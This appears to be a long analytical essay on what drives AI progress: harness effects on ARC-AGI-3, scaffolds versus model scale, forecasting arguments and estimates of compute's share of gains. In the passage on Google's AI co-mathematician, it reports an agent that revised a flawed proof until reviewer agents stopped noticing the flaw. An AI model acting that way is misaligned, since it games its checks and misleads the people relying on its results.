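In September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run, by how much reasoning Astra was set to do (costs here are in thousands of dollars, rounded):

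| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning between actions and compacts the history when it gets long. Astra's best score rose from 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness to 99.9 per cent with the adapter, or to 98.6 per cent at the same effort setting. With reasoning switched off in the adapter, Astra still scored 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

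Astra's parameters were identical in both runs, so the harness caused the difference. But the adapter adds very little clever new machinery. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, explains why memory matters so much here, using tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In the official harness, Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It also lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

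OpenAI trains and sells its models with this kind of memory, so the Standard harness arguably handicaps them. ARC Prize argues that a common interface makes comparisons fair and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Either way, the 36 or 37 points measure how much Astra's score drops when it loses a memory system it was trained to use. They are weaker evidence that developers could get another jump of that size by improving a scaffold that already works.

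Another comparison keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper with which ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at launch, with 0.50 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the same harness in September. This doesn't isolate scale, because the two models come from different companies and OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The rise therefore reflects everything that differs between the models, including any practice on similar games.

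The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different models and different harnesses. TNW had also published the comparison without that warning.

The new models raised the score by 62 percentage points and the adapter by about 37. But a score can't go above 100, and on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the ends, the new models gained 5.8 units and the adapter either 3.7 or 6.4, depending on whether one uses Astra's score at the same effort or its best score. A better check is to compare Astra with Sol. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, well below Astra's 62.7 without that help, and Sol's games were probably easier (it had scored 7.8 in the official test and 13.3 on the public games). So on this evidence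 the better model mattered more than the better memory.

A result published by Strands Agents would overturn this conclusion. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with Strands's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The vendor tested its own product, and the result would mean less if it had tuned the harness on the public games. But if independent testers confirm the score, a scaffold closed the entire gap between Opus 5 and Astra on this test.

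### Comparisons between working scaffolds

Success rates usually differ much less between two scaffolds once both have adequate memory and tools. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Readers often suspected that METR's simple scaffolds understated what the models could do, so METR tried two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.

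Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the METR scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance could explain. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. The test may be a little unfair to the commercial products, whose makers expect a person to check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended its runs by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. But METR had seen no major improvement in its earlier trials either.

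*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares harnesses with the model held fixed. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and most of those gaps could have been due to chance, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using public results for 18 models on tests of coding, browsing and scientific work. In some cases, a scaffold built for the test matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that inference prices for a given level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds can cut costs as much as two years of progress would. After accounting for cost and test difficulty, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model did.

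This is the best statistical support for the tools-based view, but the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests, and nearly all the comparisons are with one general-purpose scaffold. The models were also all from the frontier of roughly the same era, which probably reduces the share of the variation that differences between them could explain. A sample that ran from GPT-2 to Astra would surely produce a different result.

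These studies seem to disagree mostly because they start from different baselines. Giving a model working memory or a code interpreter for the first time can greatly improve its results, while replacing one competent scaffold with another mainly changes the cost. There are exceptions. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a test of reproducing scientific results, whereas METR looked for this kind of advantage and didn't find it. If the general pattern holds, scaffolding produces large gains on any given type of task, but these run out fairly quickly, and further large gains require a new kind of tool.

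### Many agents on research mathematics

An elaborate scaffold can still make a big difference when the task is hard enough. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system built on commercially available Gemini models with no special training. A coordinator agent divides a project into several lines of work, each with its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Code isn't finished until its tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts them, and a report isn't finished until every reviewer agent approves it.

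Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google built it on. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers couldn't adjust the system to them. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved.

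Zheng and colleagues give examples of the scaffold helping on their own problem set. On a question about tilings, the system turned the problem into a logical puzzle and wrote code to solve it with existing software, while Gemini alone attempted a much harder theoretical proof. On another, the system looked up the exact statement of a theorem and could match its conditions to the problem. Reviewing was less reliable, and occasionally an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw.

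The 29-point gain is the joint effect of better organisation and more inference compute. Epoch AI's usual harness limits the number of tokens a model can use, but the co-mathematician had no limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier systems. Nobody has published a run of Gemini alone with the same inference compute, so the two effects can't yet be separated.

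Newer models also overtook the scaffold quickly. Four months later OpenAI reported 98 per cent for Astra on Tier 4, though on a version of the test that Epoch AI had corrected in June. The scaffold gave mathematicians early access to abilities that a better model soon provided. Such early access is valuable, but the advantage is brief when models improve this fast.

### Models that write their own scaffolds

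Until recently people designed scaffolds by hand, and Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that hand-built procedures eventually lose to search and learning. Researchers have begun to apply search to scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (2026), by Lee and colleagues, cites a benchmark on which changing only the scaffold made a sixfold difference in performance, and automates such changes. A coding agent reads the code, logs and scores of earlier scaffolds, writes a new one, tests it and repeats the process, while the model that does the task stays fixed. According to the paper, the resulting scaffolds beat existing methods at classifying text.

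These searches can be small. The version of Meta-Harness in *HERO* (2026) had GPT-5 write three candidates per round, stopped after 4 to 11 rounds, and kept the original harness if no candidate beat it.

If this works widely, tools will improve faster and with less human effort, which favours the tools-based view. But the search uses compute, and Meta-Harness relies on a frontier model to write the candidates, so better scaffolds would partly result from better models. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is some evidence against that dependence. It trains a model with only 8 billion parameters to edit its own harness, and reports results comparable to Meta-Harness's. However, those results are for text classification, which is a very different task from solving FrontierMath problems.

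When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model wrote its own set of tools for each game, without any search procedure. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, plus another to check its predictions against what happened. When a model writes its own tools, it isn't clear whether to credit the model or the tools.

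### Whether scaffolds need a capable model

People who emphasise scale can answer much of this by pointing out that scaffolds help only models that can use them. When researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, it worked only on sufficiently large models, and the gains usually grew with size. Cotra's analogy is that a scratchpad helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old.

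The history of agents supports the reply. In 2023 Auto-GPT put GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. It became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub for a time, but users complained that it kept doing more research instead of the task. By 2026 Opus 4.5 did as well in METR's ReAct, also a very simple loop, as in Anthropic's own product. The loop had hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. But developers had also trained the newer models to work in such loops, so the models differed in training as well as in size.

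A stronger form of the reply, that bigger models always gain more, has much less support. Toolformer was small, and a calculator probably helps a model more if it is bad at arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also describe a test of truthfulness on which web browsing and picking the best of several answers improved a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters did. They warn that such a result can reflect a small benefit from size rather than a large benefit from the tool. Gundlach and colleagues found that one scaffold helped some models and hurt others on a test of general assistant tasks, while another made every model cheaper and more accurate on a scientific test. They suspect that scaffolds and compute investment complement each other but say they can't show this with their data.

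A model seems to need a certain level of ability before a given scaffold helps it, and scale has been one of the main ways of reaching that level. Above it, which models gain most depends on the scaffold and the task.

### Whether scaffolds are inference compute in disguise

The other reply from the scaling side is that a scaffold often works by running the model many more times, so its gains come from inference compute. This is clearly true of scaffolds that search or sample. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a standard coding test, although GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS used 80 times as much inference compute as a direct answer. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generates many candidate programs, shows the same tradeoff. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion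 parameters and a thousand attempts, so a thousand times more sampling made up for about a hundred times less training compute. The co-mathematician probably belongs partly in this group too.

Memory and tools can improve results without using more inference compute. Toolformer uses about as much compute per answer as an ordinary model. With its memory restored, Sol tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 while producing a sixth of the output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. Astra's runs cost less in the adapter at every effort setting, and it used 49 per cent fewer tokens there on the games it solved in both harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues also found hundredfold savings. Extra inference compute doesn't automatically improve results, since Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

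## Why all three views give scale a central role, and where the argument can fail

People who hold the strong, weak and tools-based views disagree about what developers should build next, but nearly all of them would rather have more compute than less. That agreement suggests a short argument about the next one to three years:

1. If the strong scaling view is right, more compute will bring gains in the near term.
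2. If the weak scaling view is right, more compute will bring gains in the near term.
3. If the tools-based view is right, more compute will bring gains in the near term.
4. One of the three views is roughly right.
5. So more compute will bring gains in the near term.

This argument by cases is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion is only that compute contributes to progress. That could be true even if better methods supplied most of the gains, and even if progress would continue at a decent pace after compute stopped growing. So the argument doesn't establish the largest-share claim or the slowdown claim, though people who use it often want to establish one of them.

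### What a forecaster gains from it

CeSIA's *Forecasting*, another chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, recommends splitting a forecast of AI progress into parts, such as compute, algorithms and hardware, and projecting each separately. When two methods disagree, the forecaster can express each method's forecast as a probability distribution and mix the two. In the chapter's example, recent history suggests three to four years between major breakthroughs and the compute trend suggests one and a half to two, so the mixture might give two to three years, with wide uncertainty.

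A forecaster could mix the three views in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give the strong view a weight of 30 per cent, the weak view 40 and the tools-based view 30. They then learn that next year's chip deliveries will be double what they expected, which they think would add six months of progress under the strong view, four under the weak view and one under the tools-based view. The weighted average is 3.7 months. Someone with the same estimates but weights of 10, 20 and 70 would get 2.1 months.

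Both forecasters should raise their forecasts, and they can do so without first working out which view is true. This is useful because the dispute may not be settled within three years. But they differ by almost a factor of two on how much to raise their forecasts, and they can't use the argument to resolve that difference.

### How much the first two premises assume

The first premise is close to true by definition. If scale is sufficient for transformative AI, increasing it should bring gains along the way. The main doubt is whether developers will keep paying for more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and the projected cost of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If companies can't earn that back, they may cut their spending. Further gains would then depend more on better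 algorithms, though the first premise could still be true.

The second premise assumes even more. The chapter *Scaling* defines the weak view as the claim that scale "will continue to be the primary driver of progress", so anyone who holds it has already accepted the conclusion and a good deal more. Someone might instead expect new training methods to supply most of the next three years' gains, with extra compute as a modest help. That person holds neither the weak view, so defined, nor the strong one, and may not care much about scaffolds either. The list of views omits this fairly ordinary opinion.

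The word "gains" is also ambiguous. On the weak view, more compute might improve a model's coding while doing little for work like the video editor's. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with optimising algorithms and probably with other work that is easy to check, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They think progress in narrow capabilities could speed up without a similar speed-up in broad ones. The second premise is very likely to be true if any rising benchmark counts as a gain, but much less certain if only broad improvement counts.

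### Why the tools-based premise is the weakest

Scale matters least on the tools-based view. *Scaling* grants that if model scaling stopped, outside techniques such as retrieval, tool use and combinations of models could keep advancing. According to the chapter, capabilities seem for now to have no upper limit as long as either scaling or scaffolding continues. On this view more compute is useful, so the third premise still holds. But progress doesn't require more compute, and the slowdown claim fails if scaffolds alone can maintain most of the pace.

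Scaffolds may not be able to sustain progress without better models. They seem to help much only when the model is already fairly capable, and switching between competent scaffolds usually makes little difference. If the tools-based view included these limits, it would imply that further progress depends on better models fairly soon. That would make the premise safer, but mostly because the tools-based view would then be closer to the weak scaling view.

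A more awkward problem is that the word "compute" can change its meaning between premises. Supporters of the strong view usually mean larger training runs, for pretraining or reinforcement learning. Supporters of the tools-based view may mean compute that lets agents make more attempts, or work for longer, with an existing model. If premise 1 is about training compute and premise 3 is about inference compute, the cases don't lead to the same conclusion.

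One can fix this by stating every premise in terms of total compute. A developer with twice the chips can train a bigger model, run more experiments or let its agents work for longer, and on each view at least one of these should help. The revised argument seems sound, but it gives no reason to expect that the next pretraining run will be worth its cost.

A forecaster who relies on it should watch the total number of chips in use more closely than the size of the largest training run.

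### Views the list leaves out

The fourth premise fails if none of the listed views is correct. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers the clearest alternative. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or scaffolding developers add. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is that one brain design, simple enough for the genome to specify, lets people invent farming, computers and rocket ships without a redesign for each task.

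Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind would need only about one consumer gaming GPU, even to train it from scratch. That would be a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also thinks the new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If he is right, tracking data centres would give forecasters little warning.

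An obvious objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found this algorithm already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes take a long time to find simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a large prize. These examples show that an undiscovered algorithm is possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone will find it soon. His estimate of how little compute it would need also depends on his interpretation of what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

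His objection is much weaker against the near-term argument than against one extended to 2040. He thinks artificial general intelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, so most of his probability falls after the next three years. He also accepts that scale, along with a great deal of engineering, has been driving progress in language models. A forecaster could agree with nearly everything he writes and still expect more compute to improve the models of 2027 and 2028.

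Other researchers want to replace the present approach but don't expect the replacement to need little compute. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes work on world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, on pure reinforcement learning, and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. These approaches are missing from the list too, but the conclusion could still hold if they succeed, as long as they also improve with more compute. Sutton, for example, wants a very different kind of learner and expects methods that use more computation to work best.

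Data might also deserve its own view. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of pretraining text to heavy company spending on post-training material. If good data is the bottleneck, extra chips may help little until someone produces more data. Unlike Byrnes's algorithm, a data shortage could matter within three years.

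Adding views to the list makes the fourth premise more likely to hold, but each new view needs its own premise that more compute brings gains, and some of those premises will be doubtful. Combining forecasts has the same limit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report took a weighted average over six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. This made the forecast less dependent on any one hypothesis, but it couldn't correct an error in an assumption that all six shared. One criticism of the report listed by CeSIA is that it may give compute too much importance compared with algorithms and data.

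### Agreement that rests on the same evidence

People sometimes make a different argument from the same three views. They say that because these camps disagree about so much, their agreement about scale must mean something. The strength of this argument depends on whether the camps are relying on different evidence. If three independent studies each triple the odds that a claim is true, together they raise the odds 27-fold, but if three people agree because they have read the same study, the odds only triple.

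The three views draw mostly on the same body of research. Branwen based his case on GPT-3 and the scaling curves of Kaplan and colleagues. The weak view draws on Chinchilla, and the tools-based view draws on prompts and agents built around GPT-3, GPT-4 and related models. *Scaling* uses the same estimate of algorithms' share of past gains to support both scaling views.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformer language models of 2018 to 2024. For most of that time, frontier training compute grew fast while training methods, data and scaffolds also improved. There was no period of several years in which scaffolds improved while frontier compute stayed constant. The record would therefore look much the same whether each new method needed the larger compute budgets of its time or would have worked without them.

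The argument by cases doesn't need independent sources of evidence, so this objection applies to it only in part. But most of the support for the fourth premise comes from the same seven years. If those years were unusual, all three views could be wrong at once.

### Two models that agree until compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues set out two small models that make the problem precise. In both, C stands for capability (not for training compute, as in the scaling laws), T for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The first is the conventional one, in which capability equals effective compute:

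C = A · T

The second model is an extreme case of algorithms that need scale:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability in full as long as A is below T. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute, however much the algorithms improve.

Suppose that compute freezes at T = 100 while A starts at 10 and triples every year:

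| Years after the freeze | A | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

A reaches 100 after about 2.1 years, since 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10. In the first model, capability keeps tripling, while in the second it stops at 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

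At the start, compute contributes equally in both models, since doubling it would double capability in either. But more compute is necessary for continued progress only in the second. A forecaster can't tell from the first two years of data which model applies.

No number of years of data can distinguish the two models if compute keeps growing fast enough. If T had risen fivefold a year from 100 while A tripled each year from 10, T would have stayed ahead of A and the two models would have matched every year. Freezing compute would then immediately cut capability growth from 15-fold to threefold a year under either model. The models differ in whether that threefold growth would last.

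This affects measurements of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually can't observe A and instead calculate it by dividing capability by compute. In the second model, that calculation is correct until A reaches T, but afterward it gives 100 every year. An observer would conclude that researchers had run out of ideas, even though A had kept rising, to 270 and then 810. If the developer tripled its compute at the end of year 3, capability would rise from 10,000 to 81,000, because all of the previously unused algorithmic improvement would take effect.

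*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, makes the conventional assumption that capability is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and that a better algorithm raises the line by the same amount at every scale. If better algorithms made the line steeper instead, they would help large training runs more than small ones. The paper describes that possibility but leaves testing it to future work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments at different scales, which Cunningham and colleagues consider conclusive evidence against the conventional assumption.

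The second model could still be wrong. Its sharp ceiling is a simplification, and the units of A and T are arbitrary, so nobody can say how far today's algorithms are from such a limit. If they are several years away, the ceiling may not matter to a forecast for 2028. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to get larger. If compute were frozen, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

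The choice of model also affects policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. It warns that limits on training compute might eventually become useless, for example if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. This follows from the first model, in which the T needed for a capability of 10,000 drops from 1,000 when A is 10 to 37 three years later, and keeps falling. In the second model, it stops falling at 100. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accordingly argues that if most improvements depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied.

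### The questions that decide it

The argument by cases is good enough to show that more compute will probably help. Whether near-term progress depends on compute in any stronger sense turns on questions of fact:

- How much of the improvement so far came from more compute, and how much from better methods?
- Do better methods still pay off when the amount of compute stays the same?
- Have the gains since 2024 come from larger training runs, or from other ways of spending compute?
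- How close can developers with far fewer chips stay to the leaders, and could they do it without the leaders' models to learn from?
- If compute stopped growing, how quickly could researchers, or AI systems doing research, find methods that suit the compute they had?

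## How much measured progress comes from compute

Studies that break down the sources of AI progress measure the contribution of better methods as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure productivity the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year's best model used ten times the compute of last year's and scored 12 points higher on a test. If ten times the compute normally adds 8 points, an analyst would attribute the other 4 to better methods. If it normally adds only 5, the analyst would attribute 7 to better methods. Overestimating the gain from compute therefore means underestimating algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

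The remainder also includes gains that few people would call algorithmic, such as those from better training data and from compute that was not counted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

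### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from standard collections. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow every year as methods improve:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t)  and  D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

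Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if physical compute stays constant. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

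In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to 3. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, because their data show no gain of even 10,000-fold. They say training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives about 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, and compute's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale is 58 per cent (6/10.3). They describe the share as "slightly under two-thirds", which may be the source of the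 often quoted split of 65 per cent scale and 35 per cent algorithms.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction itself using Shapley values, which average what each change contributes over every possible order of making the changes. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to compute, depending on which models they compared. Larger models and more data accounted for 59 per cent of the improvement between two recurrent network designs from 2012 and 2016, and 93 per cent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

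The 58 and 93 per cent figures differ partly because the first is a share of growth in effective compute and the second is a share of the fall in prediction error. The split also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applies the same kind of analysis to image classification and attributes about 45 per cent of progress to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data.

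### How the share changes with the growth rates

For forecasting, yearly rates are more useful than totals since 2014. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four to fivefold a year since 2010. For efficiency they list three estimates: threefold a year from Ho and colleagues, 3.5-fold from a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and tenfold from the 2026 Epoch AI post on software progress, which Anson Ho wrote. If compute grows by a factor g and efficiency by a factor h, compute's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale is:

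ln g / (ln g + ln h)

The table applies this to compute growth of 4.5-fold, the middle of the range for training compute, and 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of new AI chips. Compute used in training runs could not grow faster than the second rate forever.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute's share, compute growing 4.5-fold | Compute's share, compute growing 2.5-fold |
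|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 68% | 57% |
| 3-fold | 58% | 45% |
| 6-fold | 46% | 34% |
| 10-fold | 40% | 28% |
| 50-fold | 28% | 19% |

Compute contributes more than efficiency if compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold, but less if efficiency grows tenfold. The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. It includes post-training, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining, so some of the increase comes from the broader scope and is not evidence that methods began improving faster.

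An account of the gains from post-training also has to count the compute used for it, and companies publish very little about that. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. A rough substitute is each company's total spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but the totals include the cost of serving customers.

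OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. From this comparison, the Epoch AI post estimates a gain of two to fivefold a year, which is below the tenfold guess. A tenfold yearly gain would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe of algorithms alone, since the two designs are not that different. He thinks most of the gain came from better data, which would make the tenfold rate more plausible.

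Even with perfect data, the efficiency gain between two years may have no single value. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks which is larger, the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model or the compute 2024 methods would save in matching a 2020 model. Suppose 2024 methods could match the 2020 model with a tenth of its compute, but 2020 methods would need a hundred times the 2024 model's compute to match it. Then tenfold and a hundredfold are both correct measures of the gain. The two measures would be equal only if better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

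### The evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from both shared and private methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They adjusted the scores for guessing and fitted this equation:

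ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score as a fraction and c is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures methods that spread across the field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the model term captures what remains.

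These terms can be converted into multiples of compute. The term for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 higher than the term for the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing this difference by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a late model did as well as an early one with 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates. However, the term for the middle period is 0.702, which would mean that shared methods stopped improving in 2024. That seems unlikely, so the yearly rate is probably quite rough.

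Efficiency differed greatly between developers. By the same conversion, DeepSeek's models were 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, and Microsoft's were 60.5 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range performed as well as one near the bottom that used 41 times as much compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Developers explained 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent, and the remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. One reason compute explained so little is that most of the sample consists of existing models that somebody trained a little further. Mertens and colleagues report that 770 of the models on the main leaderboard they used come from 211 base models. Where the amount of further training wasn't known, they gave each version its base model's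 compute figure, so compute can't explain why versions with the same figure scored differently.

They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They also compared the smallest models that could score at least 15 per cent. The table shows how much each source contributed to the change in log-odds in the two comparisons.

| Source | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
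|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

At the frontier, compute contributed more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than Llama 2 did. In the second comparison, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared and private methods made up the difference about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and using that model as its teacher. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from that earlier compute, as with DistilBERT.

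### Checking the frontier result

The 80 to 90 per cent is compute's share of each leading model's fitted score, not of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2's fitted score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, presumably the compute used for the smallest model in the sample. Starting at 10^21 FLOP would give 62 and 84 per cent for the same models.

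The contributions to the improvement are a better guide, but they depend on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, 5,000 times Llama 2's. They relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large proprietary models, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, is only about 5 × 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, compute grew at most 630-fold, and at 0.789 per tenfold increase it contributed 2.2 of the 2.5 instead of 2.9. Compute would still account for 87 per cent of the improvement.

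The result is more sensitive to the estimated gain from added compute. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.467 instead of 0.789. At that rate, compute contributed 1.7 of the 2.5 points with their figure for GPT-4.5, and 1.3, about half, with the lower one. The gain from shared methods in the same sample works out to 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The sample is small, and errors in the compute figures tend to make compute look less valuable than it is, so 0.467 may be too low. But frontier models belong to this group, so the overall estimate of 0.789 may be too high for them.

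The starting point is also odd. Llama 2 70B appears as the first period's best model, but GPT-4 came out in that period, in March 2023, and was much stronger. GPT-4 almost certainly took far more compute too, so starting from it would shrink both the growth in compute and the improvement in the score. Compute's share could rise or fall as a result.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best late model was then DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times Llama 2's compute. Compute still contributed the most, at 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared methods. But the listed contributions add up to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores (30.2 and 73.2 per cent) imply a total of 1.8. The repeat is reasonable evidence that compute mattered more than shared methods, but not a reliable basis for calculating compute's share of the gain.

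Results were similar on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where compute's share of the leading model's score went from 75 to 73 per cent and shared methods gained 11-fold. Both analyses leave out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute these models use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest source. The sample ends in March 2025 and mainly covers a period when developers were improving models through larger pretraining runs, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models and agents that followed.

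### When better methods and more compute go together

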